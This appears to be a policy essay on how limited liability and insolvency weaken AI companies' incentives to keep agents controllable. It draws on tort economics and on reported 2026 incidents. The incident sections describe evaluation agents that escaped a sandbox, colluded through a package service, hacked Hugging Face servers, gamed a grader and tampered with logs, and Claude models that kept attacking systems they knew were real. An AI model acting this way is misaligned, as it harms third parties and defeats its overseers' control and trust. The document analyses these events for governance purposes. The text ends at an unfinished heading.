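# Limited liability, uncompensated catastrophe and AI companies' incentives to keep their systems controllable

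## Who pays when an AI system escapes control

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build artificial intelligence (AI) systems that increasingly work as agents. An agent is software that is given a goal and pursues it over many steps, running code, using websites and handing tasks to other agents, with little human supervision. Agents are useful because nobody has to approve each step, but this also means they can do a good deal of damage before anybody notices.

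Controllability is the degree to which the people responsible for an AI system can restrict, correct and shut it down, and can rely on it to stay within what they authorized. A company can improve controllability by sealing its test environments more tightly, reading its agents' logs as they run, training a model for longer against cheating, or postponing a release, but these measures take resources that could have gone into a better product sooner. Care means giving up money, time or capability to lower the chance of a loss of control. Loss of control means that an AI system acts outside its authorization in a way its operators cannot promptly stop. The definition covers a system that pursues its own ambitions, and also one that misjudges where its task ends and does harm for a week before anyone looks.

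An AI company decides how much care to take, and other people may suffer if it takes too little. Economists call this kind of harm to others an externality. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) treats it as the core policy problem of advanced AI and contrasts it with climate change. The damage from a ton of carbon dioxide is roughly known, so a government can tax emissions in advance, even though nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular emitter. With AI, nobody can readily measure how much danger a given model adds, but once harm occurs, investigators have a fair chance of tracing it to one system and one developer, so any payment tends to come after the accident.

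This is a problem for tail risk, a low-probability outcome whose harm is so large that it makes up much of the expected loss (the harm multiplied by its probability). Weil imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial and deceives and coerces people into joining because it has too few volunteers. A hundred participants suffer $100,000 of harm each, or $10 million in all. If deploying such an unreliable system also carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, the expected loss from that chance would be $2 billion, 200 times the harm that actually happened. If the catastrophe never happens, ordinary damages cover only the $10 million. If it does happen, the harm is what Weil calls uninsurable, and either the award bankrupts the developer long before the victims are fully compensated or no working court is left to make an award.

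So the incentive to be careful becomes a matter of accounting: of the expected loss from a failure, what share falls on whoever decides how careful to be? Call that fraction the internalized share. Let p be the probability of the failure, H the harm to everyone, and A the value at stake, which is the most the decision-maker can lose if the failure happens. Everyone together faces an expected loss of p × H. The decision-maker faces at most p × A, or p × H where the harm is smaller than A. Divide the second amount by the first and the probability cancels:

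internalized share = min(A, H) / H

A firm with $1 billion at stake bears the full cost of a $500 million accident but only a tenth of the cost of a $10 billion one, however likely each is. The formula gives the maximum share the firm would bear, because it assumes the firm pays up to its limit. The incidents of 2026 give some reason to doubt that assumption.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

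To decide what safeguards its models need before release, OpenAI tests how well they can hack. In one test, ExploitGym, a model has to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the "flag". OpenAI runs the test in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, and switches off the filters used in its public products so that it can measure the model's full hacking ability.

The isolation failed in July 2026, and OpenAI described what happened in a technical report that August. From July 8, agents exploited a flaw in an internal service for downloading software packages and reached the public internet. They had also turned that service into a message board where agents with separate tasks swapped passwords and techniques. They inferred that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might hold solutions to the test. Between July 11 and 13 they ran code on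 41 of its production servers, obtained production credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. They gained nothing from this, and OpenAI explains in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that most of the agents already had the flag through cheating and kept going because they wrongly believed the grader would also check how they had found it.

Nobody stopped the agents promptly. On June 27 a monitoring tool flagged odd traffic in the research network, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the package service to exchange messages. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. A week later the agents' traffic crashed the service. OpenAI took it offline, closed the holes it had found and resumed the tests on July 7. It next noticed something suspicious on July 19 and connected this with Hugging Face a day later.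 By then Hugging Face had announced an attack by an autonomous AI agent, without knowing whose agent it was. Stopping the run in June might or might not have prevented the July intrusion. OpenAI would certainly have lost some testing time, which is the kind of sacrifice a company has to make to be careful.

Two staff members of METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research worked at OpenAI for only six days in total, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI had asked them to look only at July 7 to 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period excluded the early signs in May and June and the agents' later break-in to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. The investigators found that about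 1,200 agents were on the message board that week. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher, writes that the agents had a universal cheat for the test within four hours and then spent days on ways to trick the scorer, including attempts to tamper with logs.

Hugging Face had to pay to contain the intrusion and work out what had happened. Jacobs, in *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack*, reports that commercial AI tools refused to process the attack code, so the company ran an open model on its own machines to go through more than 17,000 of the attackers' actions. The cost of this work does not appear to be public. OpenAI spent 3 million hours of computing on its own inquiry into what its agents had done. Experts interviewed for *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (Forlini, 2026) valued this at between $4 million and $15 million, though OpenAI may have moved the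 capacity over from its research budget.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for the complete records of what the agents did and for $100 million worth of computing power to help developers and researchers build better defenses, so even the $100 million was meant more for the field at large than for his company's losses. By late July OpenAI had publicly agreed to neither request. The Russian-language article *Hugging Face потребовала от OpenAI $100 млн после инцидента с ИИ-атакой* (2026) relays a CNN interview in which Delangue described good talks with OpenAI and ruled out a lawsuit, saying that a company of about 200 people had neither the means nor the wish for long litigation against the largest AI developers. Hugging Face had reported the break-in to law enforcement before it knew the source, but The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems,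 companies say* quotes Delangue as seeing "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part.

In a lawsuit filed on September 29, a New York nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, asked a San Francisco court to bar OpenAI and its agents from entering computer systems without authorization. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* that the group seeks no damages, Hugging Face is not a party, and OpenAI calls the case "completely without merit".

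According to the public record, each company has borne its own costs. The incident did not threaten OpenAI's solvency. The victim, a small company that wanted good relations with the rest of the industry, bore its loss because it chose not to claim compensation.

### The breaches Anthropic found in its own records

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. It disclosed on July 30, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), that Claude had broken into the real systems of three organizations in six of those runs. Claude had been told that it had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, an outside evaluation firm.

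The most serious case involved a fictional target that shared its name with a real company's web domain. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company, extracted credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. It recognized in all four runs that the system was real, but that did not lead it to stop in any of them. Another model, Claude Mythos 5, published a malicious package on the public registry for Python software. The package stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One was a scanner at a security company, and the model used the company's stolen credentials to extend its attack. In the last case, an internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped the attack once it concluded that the target was real.

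Anthropic argues that these incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, meaning the models' training to do what people intend. The argument has some merit, since the models were acting on false information that the company had given them. But the distinction matters less for who bears the losses, because the organizations with the open databases had no say in how carefully anyone configured Anthropic's tests.

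Neither of the two organizations that Anthropic had reached by July 30 had noticed a breach. The company wrote that it was working with them "to remediate" and mentioned no payment. The earliest of the first three incidents dated from April. In September Anthropic added a fourth, from January, which its first review had missed, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*. Victims who don't know about a breach can't claim compensation for it. If Anthropic hadn't gone looking, it would probably have paid nothing toward these losses, although it could have covered them many times over.

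OpenAI called its own case a "warning shot". A warning incident here means an accident that is small enough to compensate but reveals the risk of a far larger one. How much these accidents reveal is disputed. Jacobs notes that some security researchers blame the Hugging Face breach on a badly isolated test environment, which would make it a familiar kind of human error. Still, the companies treat the larger risk as a real possibility. In its IPO filing, Anthropic told prospective shareholders that AI systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention", as Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports. Anthropic also admits in the filing, as quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, that the insurance industry as a whole may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI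 incident.

### Four failures and the people who might prevent them

"Catastrophic" is too broad a term for an argument about incentives, because a person who would lose everything in one disaster might lose almost nothing in another. Four hypothetical failures, not meant as forecasts, illustrate the difference.

1. **$10 billion of damage to other companies.** One developer's agents spread through the networks of customers and strangers, destroy data and halt business for days. The victims know who they are, and the courts are open.
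2. **$5 trillion of economy-wide damage, after which the state survives.** Payments, power and transport fail together for weeks. Claimants can still sue, but there are millions of them and one defendant.
3. **AI systems that run a state's police and armed forces stop obeying.** This need not destroy much property. What disappears is the government's power to enforce anything, including a court's judgment.
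4. **Human extinction.** Nobody remains to claim damages or to pay them.

Those who decide how much care to take differ in what they can lose. A company owes the damages a court awards and can lose everything it owns. A shareholder can lose the price of the shares but does not owe the company's debts. A founder's fortune, reputation and life's work are often tied to one firm, and a founder can also die in a disaster like anyone else. "Ruler" here means the person or small group that holds power in an autocracy and that no regular election can remove. A ruler may lose office and, with it, liberty or life.

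A hypothetical example shows why the size of the failure matters so much. Suppose a company with $100 billion at stake faces, in a given year, a 1 in 100 chance of the $10 billion failure and a 1 in 1,000 chance of the $5 trillion one. The expected loss to everyone is $100 million from the smaller failure and $5 billion from the larger, or $5.1 billion in total. The company bears all of the expected loss from the smaller failure. It can lose at most $100 billion in the larger one, so its expected loss from that is also $100 million. Its internalized share is therefore $200 million of the $5.1 billion, or about 4 percent, even though it would pay for the more likely accident in full. Preventing the larger failure is worth $5 billion a year to the public but only $100 million a year to the company.

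The harm from the last two failures is hard to measure in money, and in the case of extinction, the share of the harm that falls on the decision-maker can mislead. Any one person's death would be about one eight-billionth of all deaths, so this share is close to zero for everyone, including founders and rulers. But each of them would still lose everything they have, which can be a strong reason for care. The share should therefore be considered alongside the absolute size of the decision-maker's loss.

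## Limited liability and companies that cannot pay for the harm they cause

A company may pay for less harm than it causes because the law protects its owners or because the money does not exist. Under limited liability, shareholders do not owe the company's debts. A company is judgment-proof if the damages a court would award exceed its assets. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986), the article on which most later work builds, applies the term to anyone who cannot pay in full, so even a company with $200 billion is judgment-proof if it causes a large enough disaster.

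Writers often merge limited liability with the inability to pay because both tend to matter in the same cases, but either can occur alone. A plumber who causes a gas explosion and has no company is personally liable for all the damage, but may own little more than a van. A rich corporation can put a dangerous plant in a subsidiary with few assets and leave the victims to collect from the subsidiary, although the parent could have paid them. *How Corporate Individualism Challenges Modern Tort Theory* (Harris, 2025) describes how the law lets businesses escape liability by moving risky work into separately incorporated companies. A reform that makes shareholders liable for a company's debts puts more money at stake only if the shareholders have money of their own.

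### Bhopal and Fukushima

In December 1984, methyl isocyanate gas leaked from a pesticide plant in the Indian city of Bhopal. Indian claims tribunals later awarded compensation for more than 5,000 deaths and more than half a million injuries, and other estimates of the deaths are several times higher. The American company Union Carbide Corporation owned 50.9 percent of Union Carbide India Limited, which owned the plant. India sued the parent company in New York, where a judge sent the case to the Indian courts. India had claimed more than $3 billion but settled in 1989 for $470 million, which was less than $1,000 for each person who eventually received compensation.

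Union Carbide settled for a small sum even though it could have paid more. During the case, it had promised an Indian court that it would keep $3 billion of assets free of other creditors' claims, more than six times what it and its subsidiary later paid. But it had always denied that a parent company is liable for its subsidiary's accident, and because the case settled, no court ever decided this. Years of litigation with an uncertain outcome gave the company bargaining power, and most of the victims were too poor to wait.

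At the time of the Fukushima nuclear accident in March 2011, Japanese law made the plant's operator, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), liable without proof of fault and set no cap on what it owed, but required it to hold only ¥120 billion of insurance or other security for the site. By late 2023 the government estimated the total cost of compensation, decontamination and decommissioning at ¥23.4 trillion, about seven times TEPCO's market value just before the accident. Although its liability was unlimited, TEPCO didn't have the money, so the state set up a fund to finance the compensation. TEPCO and Japan's other nuclear operators are to repay the fund over decades. In 2012 the state also put ¥1 trillion into TEPCO in exchange for control.

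The rescue got money to victims and kept TEPCO out of bankruptcy, which spared its lenders losses. Shareholders lost most, but not all, of their investment. Companies that expect a bailout have less to lose and so less reason to be careful, an effect that Trout (2025) calls "charity hazard" in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks and argues for more insurance, but the point about bailouts does not depend on that.

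A group of TEPCO shareholders also tried to make individual managers pay. In 2022 the Tokyo District Court ordered four former executives to pay the company ¥13.3 trillion for failing to prepare for a large tsunami. They could have paid only a tiny fraction of that, but the threat of losing everything they own can make executives careful even if a court can't collect the full sum. In June 2025, however, the Tokyo High Court reversed the ruling and found that the executives could not have foreseen a tsunami of that size. An AI executive could raise the same defense after an unprecedented disaster, and it would be more likely to succeed if the disaster was very unusual.

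### Why the law protects shareholders, and whom it leaves unprotected

Easterbrook and Fischel gave the standard economic defense of the rule in their 1985 article *Limited Liability and the Corporation*. If every shareholder were liable for all of a company's debts, somebody with $500 of shares in an AI developer could owe billions. Spreading savings over many companies would no longer be safe, since each new holding would add another way to be ruined. Investors would put their money in a few firms and watch them closely. They would also have to watch each other, because the courts would collect from whichever shareholders had money. And a share would be worth less to a rich buyer than to a poor one, who has less to lose, so it would be hard for a stock market to set a single price.

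This argument is strong against making each shareholder liable for everything. Hansmann and Kraakman (1991), in *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts*, proposed a milder rule, under which the owner of 1 percent of the shares owes 1 percent of whatever damages the company cannot pay. Each shareholder's part of the damages then doesn't depend on the wealth of the others. They would apply this rule to torts, the wrongs for which a victim can sue without having a contract with the wrongdoer, and keep limited liability for debts to ordinary lenders. A bank can look at a company's accounts and charge more interest or ask the owners for a guarantee, but someone whose hospital loses power because of an escaped AI agent has no chance to negotiate terms beforehand.

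Hansmann and Kraakman did not claim to have settled the question, because it depends on facts that were hard to measure. They concluded only that defenders of limited liability now had to justify it. Their proposal might also be hard to enforce, because collecting from the owners of a large public company might take hundreds of thousands of lawsuits, and the riskiest shares might end up with foreign owners whom other countries' laws protect.

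LoPucki (2026), in *Against Limited Liability*, accepts Easterbrook and Fischel's points that limited liability makes it easier for investors to spread their investments and reduces their need to watch other shareholders, but he dismisses most of the rest of their case. He argues that limited liability attracts capital only to the extent that the companies receiving it push their tort losses onto others. That seems too strong, because people may avoid a good project when they cannot judge a remote risk. Simkovic (2018), in *Limited Liability and the Known Unknown*, is also critical of the rule but grants that it may help investors overcome such fears and so support growth. LoPucki is on firmer ground when he says that American states adopted limited liability to attract or keep businesses, well before tort claims grew in the 1960s and 1970s, so they did not design the rule for disasters.

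The size of the problem is uncertain. LoPucki cites Simkovic for an estimate that business owners shifted $4.3 trillion of risk and loss onto others in 2017, about 20 percent of American GDP. Simkovic's introduction gives a range of 5 to 20 percent for the known costs that economic activity imposes on other people, so LoPucki's figure is at the top of that range. Some of these costs would remain even without limited liability. For example, people made ill by a solvent factory's smoke bear the cost themselves when nobody can prove which factory was responsible.

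LoPucki names AI among the technologies that could make the problem worse. He expects the entities that run such activities to have, by design, "neither the ability nor the intention to pay". That would describe a shell company well, but it fits the largest AI developers poorly because they own valuable businesses that they would not want to lose.

Even so, a large company can put less at risk than its size suggests. Hansmann and Kraakman point to the cigarette maker Philip Morris, which set up a holding company partly to protect each of its businesses from the others' liabilities. After the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989, Shell planned to use independent contractors to move its crude oil. Borrowing has a similar effect, because in an American bankruptcy lenders with collateral collect before accident victims do. If an AI company pledges its data centers to its lenders, people harmed by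 its systems can recover little from those data centers. So A, the value at stake in the formulas, can be much smaller than the value of the equipment a company uses.

### How much care a company buys when it cannot pay in full

Shavell modeled how limited assets affect safety. In his model, a company spends x on care, and the probability of an accident is p(x). More care lowers p(x), but each further dollar lowers it by less. H is again the harm, and A is what the company can lose, here its assets. The company is strictly liable, which means it is liable for any accident it causes, whether or not it was careless. Shavell also lets companies be averse to risk, but the simpler version here assumes that they care only about expected cost.

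Society as a whole bears the cost of the care and the full expected harm, so the best level of care minimizes

x + p(x) × H

The company pays for the care too, but it can lose no more than its assets. It minimizes

x + p(x) × min(A, H)

If A is at least as large as H, the two expressions are the same and the company chooses the right amount of care. If A is smaller, the company spends too little on care because its payments would be less than the harm. It stops when another dollar of care would reduce its expected payments by less than a dollar, even if that dollar would still reduce expected harm by more than a dollar.

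An example with invented numbers shows how much sooner. In billions of dollars, H = 5,000 for the $5 trillion failure from the list of four. Suppose the company has assets of A = 200 and the probability of the failure is p(x) = 0.02/(1 + x). With no care the probability is 2 percent, and the first billion dollars of care halves it to 1 percent.

That first billion removes $50 billion of expected harm and saves the company $2 billion in expected payments, so the company spends it. A second billion would cut the probability to about 0.67 percent. Society would gain nearly $17 billion, but the company would save only about $0.67 billion, less than the $1 billion it would spend, so it stops at x = 1.

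Society's best choice is the x at which the derivative of x + 100/(1 + x) is zero. This gives (1 + x)² = 100, so x = 9 and the probability of disaster is 0.2 percent. For the company, the same condition is (1 + x)² = 0.02 × 200 = 4, which confirms x = 1. Its internalized share is 200/5,000, or 4 percent, and it accepts a 1 percent probability of disaster, five times the probability under society's best choice.

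Care rises with assets, but more slowly than the assets do, since 1 + x grows with the square root of A. A company with $1,500 billion has 7.5 times the assets of the company with $200 billion and spends about 4.5 times as much on care. A company with less than $50 billion spends nothing. Shavell proved the general result that care is zero at very low assets and then increases with wealth. Once the harm exceeds the company's assets, its spending on care no longer depends on how large the harm is. The company with $200 billion spends $1 billion on care whether the disaster would cost $500 billion or $5 trillion.

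Limited assets also affect which projects a company starts. With x = 1 the company pays $1 billion for care and expects to lose $2 billion, so it puts the cost of the risk at $3 billion. A project that earns it $10 billion therefore looks very profitable to the company. The cost to society is $19 billion even with the best possible care, and $51 billion with the care the company takes. The project should not go ahead unless other people gain a great deal from it. Shavell's own example was an electric utility with $100 million that builds a nuclear plant because it could lose only that $100 million in an accident costing billions.

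Such a company will not usually solve the problem by buying insurance either. If it bought a policy that covered the whole $5 trillion, 96 percent of the premium would pay for losses that it would otherwise leave to the victims. Shavell shows that a company concerned only with expected cost would buy no coverage. This is the reason for the compulsory insurance and minimum-asset rules that Shavell (2005) later analyzed.

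A negligence rule can improve matters, because a company that took the care the law requires owes nothing even if the accident happens. Suppose a court requires x = 9. The company with $1,500 billion could spend about $4.5 billion on care and expect to pay about $5.5 billion in damages, or it could spend $9 billion on care and owe nothing. The second option is cheaper, so the company takes full care even though it could never pay for the disaster in full. With these numbers, any company with more than $1,250 billion at stake would do the same, but the one with $200 billion would still choose x = 1 and risk a judgment.

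This is an advantage of negligence over strict liability, and it matters most for very large companies. But it depends on the court knowing how much care is right and being able to check that the company took it. Judges can ask whether a trucking company serviced its brakes, but they have no comparable standard for how long a developer should test a new model before release. If they set the standard too low, the company has a financial reason to do no more than the standard requires.

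### When the company may never have to pay

The calculation so far assumes that the company pays whenever the failure happens. But victims may choose not to sue, like Hugging Face, or may not notice the harm, like two of the organizations that Claude broke into. Others may know of the harm but be unable to prove which company's agent caused it.

Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan argue in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures* that economists should distinguish an injurer who escapes liability from one who is liable but cannot pay. Earlier writers had used the same terms for both. In the model, the two problems multiply. If the company with $200 billion pays only one time in ten, the failure costs it $20 billion on average. Spending the first $1 billion on care would halve the probability of failure but save the company only $0.2 billion, so it takes no care and the probability stays at 2 percent.

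The table compares the cases under strict liability, in billions of dollars. The last column adds the cost of care to the expected harm.

| Assets at stake | How often the company pays | Care chosen | Probability of the failure | Expected cost to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Society's best choice | – | 9 | 0.2% | 19 |
| 1,500 | Always | 4.5 | 0.37% | 23 |
| 200 | Always | 1 | 1% | 51 |
| 1,500 | One time in ten | 0.7 | 1.2% | 58 |
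| 200 | One time in ten | 0 | 2% | 100 |

The company with $1,500 billion in assets that usually escapes liability takes less care than the much smaller one that always has to pay, because large assets give a company a reason to take care only if it is likely to have to pay damages from them.

If escaping liability were the only problem, courts could correct for it by awarding ten times the harm in the one case in ten that reached them. For the $10 billion failure, a company would need at least $100 billion to pay such an award. For the $5 trillion failure, the award would be $50 trillion, but the court would still collect the same $200 billion. In the last two of the four failures, where the state can no longer enforce its laws or nobody survives, no court will collect anything. The company could still lose its business in the disaster, but liability law would add nothing to that loss.

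### Care that prevents a disaster and care that contains it

Shavell treats care as something like attention or effort, which does not reduce the money available to victims, but a good deal of AI safety costs money. Beard (1990), in *Bankruptcy and Care Choice*, showed that when care and damages come out of the same assets, a company that might go bankrupt can take too much care as well as too little. It can take too much because victims cannot recover money already spent on safety, so if an accident bankrupts the company, they have in effect paid for the safety measure.

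In principle, this means that companies with too few assets are not always too careless, but it makes almost no difference with the numbers used here. The accident happens one time in a hundred, so the victims finance about one cent of each extra dollar of care. The company with $200 billion raises its spending on care from $1 billion to about $1.005 billion. Only companies with assets very close to the full $5 trillion spend too much on care, and the excess is at most about $10 million. Beard's effect would matter more for common accidents whose harm only slightly exceeds the company's assets.

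*When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?* (Dari-Mattiacci and de Geest, 2004) raises a more serious complication by separating care that makes an accident less likely from care that makes it less harmful. Radar helps a ship avoid a collision, while lifeboats save people after one. Suppose a company has assets of 100 and causes an accident 10 percent of the time. If it saves money on lifeboats and the harm rises from 120 to 240, the expected harm doubles from 12 to 24, but the company's expected payment stays at 10 because either accident would take everything it has. If it saves money on radar instead and the probability of an accident doubles, its expected payment also doubles, to 20.

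A company that an accident would bankrupt has some financial reason to prevent the accident but none to limit the damage, unless it could limit the damage enough to survive. It may even overspend on prevention while spending nothing on containment.

This may be the theory's most troubling result for AI, because controllability includes being able to stop a system after something has gone wrong. Sealing a test environment mainly lowers the chance that agents get out, while live monitoring and a reliable way to shut down every copy mainly limit what they do afterward. Suppose the company with $200 billion and a 1 percent chance of disaster could install an emergency shutdown system that cut the harm from $5 trillion to $1 trillion. This would reduce the expected harm to society by $40 billion. But either disaster would bankrupt the company, so its liability would give it no reason to pay for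 the shutdown system.

OpenAI's slow response in the summer of 2026 was not an example of this, because the company could easily have paid for all the damage its agents did to Hugging Face. Many measures make accidents both less likely and less severe, as when a driver slows down. A company that buys monitoring to avoid small incidents may therefore get some protection against large ones too. Dari-Mattiacci and de Geest find that with such measures even a company that would go bankrupt takes some care. *Judgment proofness under four different precaution technologies* (2005), by the same economists, shows that the best way for courts to set damages depends on whether a company can only prevent an accident or can also contain one.

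### What happened when companies had more or less to lose

Economists have studied what companies did when the law changed how much they stood to lose, although no one can run an experiment on trillion-dollar disasters.

Boomhower studied Texas oil and gas producers in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019). A producer that goes bankrupt can leave behind wells that leak into groundwater, and the state then has to plug them. Texas had let many small producers pay only a modest annual fee. A 2001 law required them to post a bond, which is a financial firm's promise to pay if the producer doesn't. The bonds ranged from $25,000 to $250,000, depending on the number of wells. The requirement took effect for each producer when its annual license came up for renewal, so Boomhower could compare producers that already had to post a bond with those that did not yet.

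A working-paper version of the study found that about 6 percent of producers left the business immediately. Those that left were mostly small and more likely to have poor environmental records. Among the producers that stayed, the smallest 80 percent produced about 4 percent less oil. Well blowouts and water contamination fell sharply. Much of the production moved to larger companies with better records.

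This is good evidence for Shavell's mechanism, because the timing of the rule had little to do with how careful an operator was. But the operators were very different from AI developers. Plugging a well has a known price, and financial firms had enough experience to judge which operators were likely to leave wells unplugged. Texas also had thousands of producers, so careless ones could leave and others could take over their wells. Only a few companies build the most capable AI systems, and driving one out of the market could leave its rivals with more customers and the same incentives. A bond for AI would have to work by making the existing companies more careful.

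In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the US Supreme Court decided when a parent company must pay to clean up pollution from its subsidiary's plant. Some lower courts had held parents responsible because they controlled the subsidiary. The Supreme Court ruled that a parent is liable only if it ran the polluting plant itself or abused the corporate form so badly that a court could disregard it. The ruling gave parents new protection in the parts of the country where courts had used the looser standard, and changed little elsewhere.

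*The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2021) compared plants in the two groups before and after the ruling. Toxic emissions from the subsidiaries whose parents gained protection rose by 5 to 9 percent relative to the others. Their plants invested less in equipment to reduce pollution, as the care model predicts, and did not appear to produce more. Differences among the companies also suggested that the risk of insolvency contributed to the effect.

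This study is closer to AI in one respect, because it covers large corporate groups with professional managers and lawyers. These groups responded to a change in an obscure legal boundary, and a large technology company that moved its riskiest AI work into a subsidiary might respond similarly. But 5 to 9 percent is a modest change, and it concerns emissions that plants release every day and must report to the government. An AI company can't change the catastrophic harm it causes by a few percent and observe the result. The finding supports the direction of Shavell's prediction better than it supports any estimate of how far companies' care falls short.

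In the oldest of the three studies, *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards* (1990), Ringleb and Wiggins examined whether liability changes the size of companies. They studied American industries between 1967 and 1980, when companies faced growing liability for diseases that appear years after exposure. The number of small firms rose faster in hazardous industries than general trends would predict. Ringleb and Wiggins estimated that attempts to avoid liability had increased the number of small corporations in the economy by roughly 20 percent.

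The evidence here is weaker because federal safety and environmental rules also multiplied in those years, and rules that were easier on small firms could have produced some of the pattern. Hansmann and Kraakman add that the study does not report how many of the new firms were subsidiaries of larger ones. Ringleb and Wiggins took their result as a sign that tort liability may be a poor way to control hazardous industries, but Hansmann and Kraakman thought it was a reason to reconsider limited liability.

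Ringleb and Wiggins's result carries over least well to the companies that train the largest models, which cannot be tiny because training takes enormous amounts of computing power. Hansmann and Kraakman's analysis suggests that limited liability may even encourage these companies to grow. A small taxi company has reason to stay small, since each new cab is one more asset that accident victims can claim. But if a company runs a low risk of a disaster far beyond its value, such as Hansmann and Kraakman's example of Bhopal, and that risk grows faster than its output, expansion can be attractive because other people bear most of the additional risk. Ringleb and Wiggins's pattern is more plausible among businesses that use AI agents, since a firm with a rented model and a few employees can run thousands of them.

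*The Judgement Proof Opportunity* finds that market power, such as a few large developers might have, never fully makes up for companies lacking the assets to pay for their accidents. Market power can sometimes make up for a company ignoring its pollution, because a polluter with little competition tends to produce less in order to keep its prices high, and so pollutes less. In some cases this cancels out the harm from ignoring the pollution.

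## How much of a catastrophe AI companies could pay for

In the care model, a company with $200 billion to lose took far less care than one with $1.5 trillion. Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026. This initial public offering (IPO) left it with more than $200 billion in cash, and investors valued the whole company at up to $1.5 trillion. Its financial incentive to take care depends on which of these amounts it would lose in a disaster.

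### What Anthropic has and what it has promised to pay

Anthropic held $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments on June 30, 2026, according to the newsletter thezvi, which cites the registration statement Anthropic released in October before listing its shares. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic IPO Prices At $83, Raises A Record $107 Billion* (2026) reports that Anthropic sold about 956 million new shares at $83 each in the IPO, which brought in about $79 billion. It raised another $26 billion by selling shares privately to business partners. If its cash and investments otherwise hardly changed between June and November, Anthropic had roughly $235 billion after these sales.

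Anthropic will need most of that money for computers. It has committed to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure, as Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports. Some of the payments run until 2045, but $70.7 billion falls due in the year to September 2027. About half falls due before the end of 2030, according to The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO*. Anthropic may also have to pay $150 billion to $175 billion under agreements that do not fix an amount, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026).

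Anthropic gets computing power in return for these payments and would normally cover them out of revenue, which reached $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Four such quarters would bring in slightly less than the $70.7 billion due over the next year, so revenue has to grow to cover them. If customers left after a disaster, Anthropic would still have to pay Google $111 billion, Amazon $110 billion and Microsoft $31 billion "regardless of actual usage". A year without revenue would reduce the $235 billion to about $165 billion, before salaries.

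### Why a trillion-dollar company does not have a trillion dollars

At $83 a share, Anthropic was worth about $1.1 trillion, counting only the shares that existed after the offering. The $1.5 trillion figure also counts employees' stock options, shares that employees have yet to earn, and shares reserved for future grants. The lower figure is safer for this purpose because it leaves out shares that nobody owns and so nobody could lose.

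A company can turn market value into cash by selling new shares. Suppose a court ordered Anthropic to pay $100 billion and nothing else about its prospects changed. Investors would then value the company at about $1 trillion instead of $1.1 trillion, and it could easily sell enough shares to pay. In principle, it could pay damages almost as large as its whole market value this way, leaving its existing shareholders with almost nothing.

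But after a catastrophe, buyers would pay only what they thought the shares were worth then, when customers might be leaving and governments might be restricting the company's models. Anthropic's value changes a lot even without a catastrophe. Some investors cut their estimate of it from roughly $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion after the company disclosed financial details at an investor event, according to The Standard. On the first day of trading, the shares opened at $111.50 and soon fell to around $99, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut*. That drop took about $165 billion off the value of the shares outstanding.

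Much of the value also lies in things that victims could not easily seize and sell. Trout points out that the assets of AI startups are mostly skilled staff and intangible property such as algorithms. Unlike a data center, which a court can order sold, researchers can leave. California law does not let employers stop staff from joining a competitor, and when OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023, more than 700 employees threatened to leave.

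Victims would have to share what was left with other creditors. In an American bankruptcy, creditors without collateral generally share the remaining money in proportion to their claims. Suppose victims were owed $300 billion, Anthropic had $235 billion, and its suppliers claimed the full $900 billion. The victims would hold a quarter of all claims and receive about $59 billion, or 20 cents for each dollar they were owed.

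The suppliers' claims would probably be smaller than that, because they could rent the computers to somebody else. If their claims came to $200 billion, the victims would receive $141 billion, or 47 cents on the dollar. But an AI disaster might also reduce demand for computers, which would make them harder to rent out. According to *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026), the filing also discloses uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover somebody else's losses without limit. Customers or partners could therefore bring large claims of their own.

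Several suppliers, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, also bought shares in the private sale. They might put in more money to protect their investment and their contracts if an accident harmed only Anthropic, but in an economy-wide disaster they would have losses of their own to deal with.

For deterrence, however, it does not matter who gets the money. If a disaster wiped out Anthropic's shares, shareholders would lose $1.1 trillion whether the money went to victims, suppliers or nobody. So $1.1 trillion is closer to what the owners could lose, although a reasonable estimate of what victims could collect is $235 billion, less whatever other creditors take. The larger figure assumes that the disaster destroys the business, and whether it does depends on customers, staff and governments as well as courts.

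### OpenAI, Alphabet, Meta and the smaller developers

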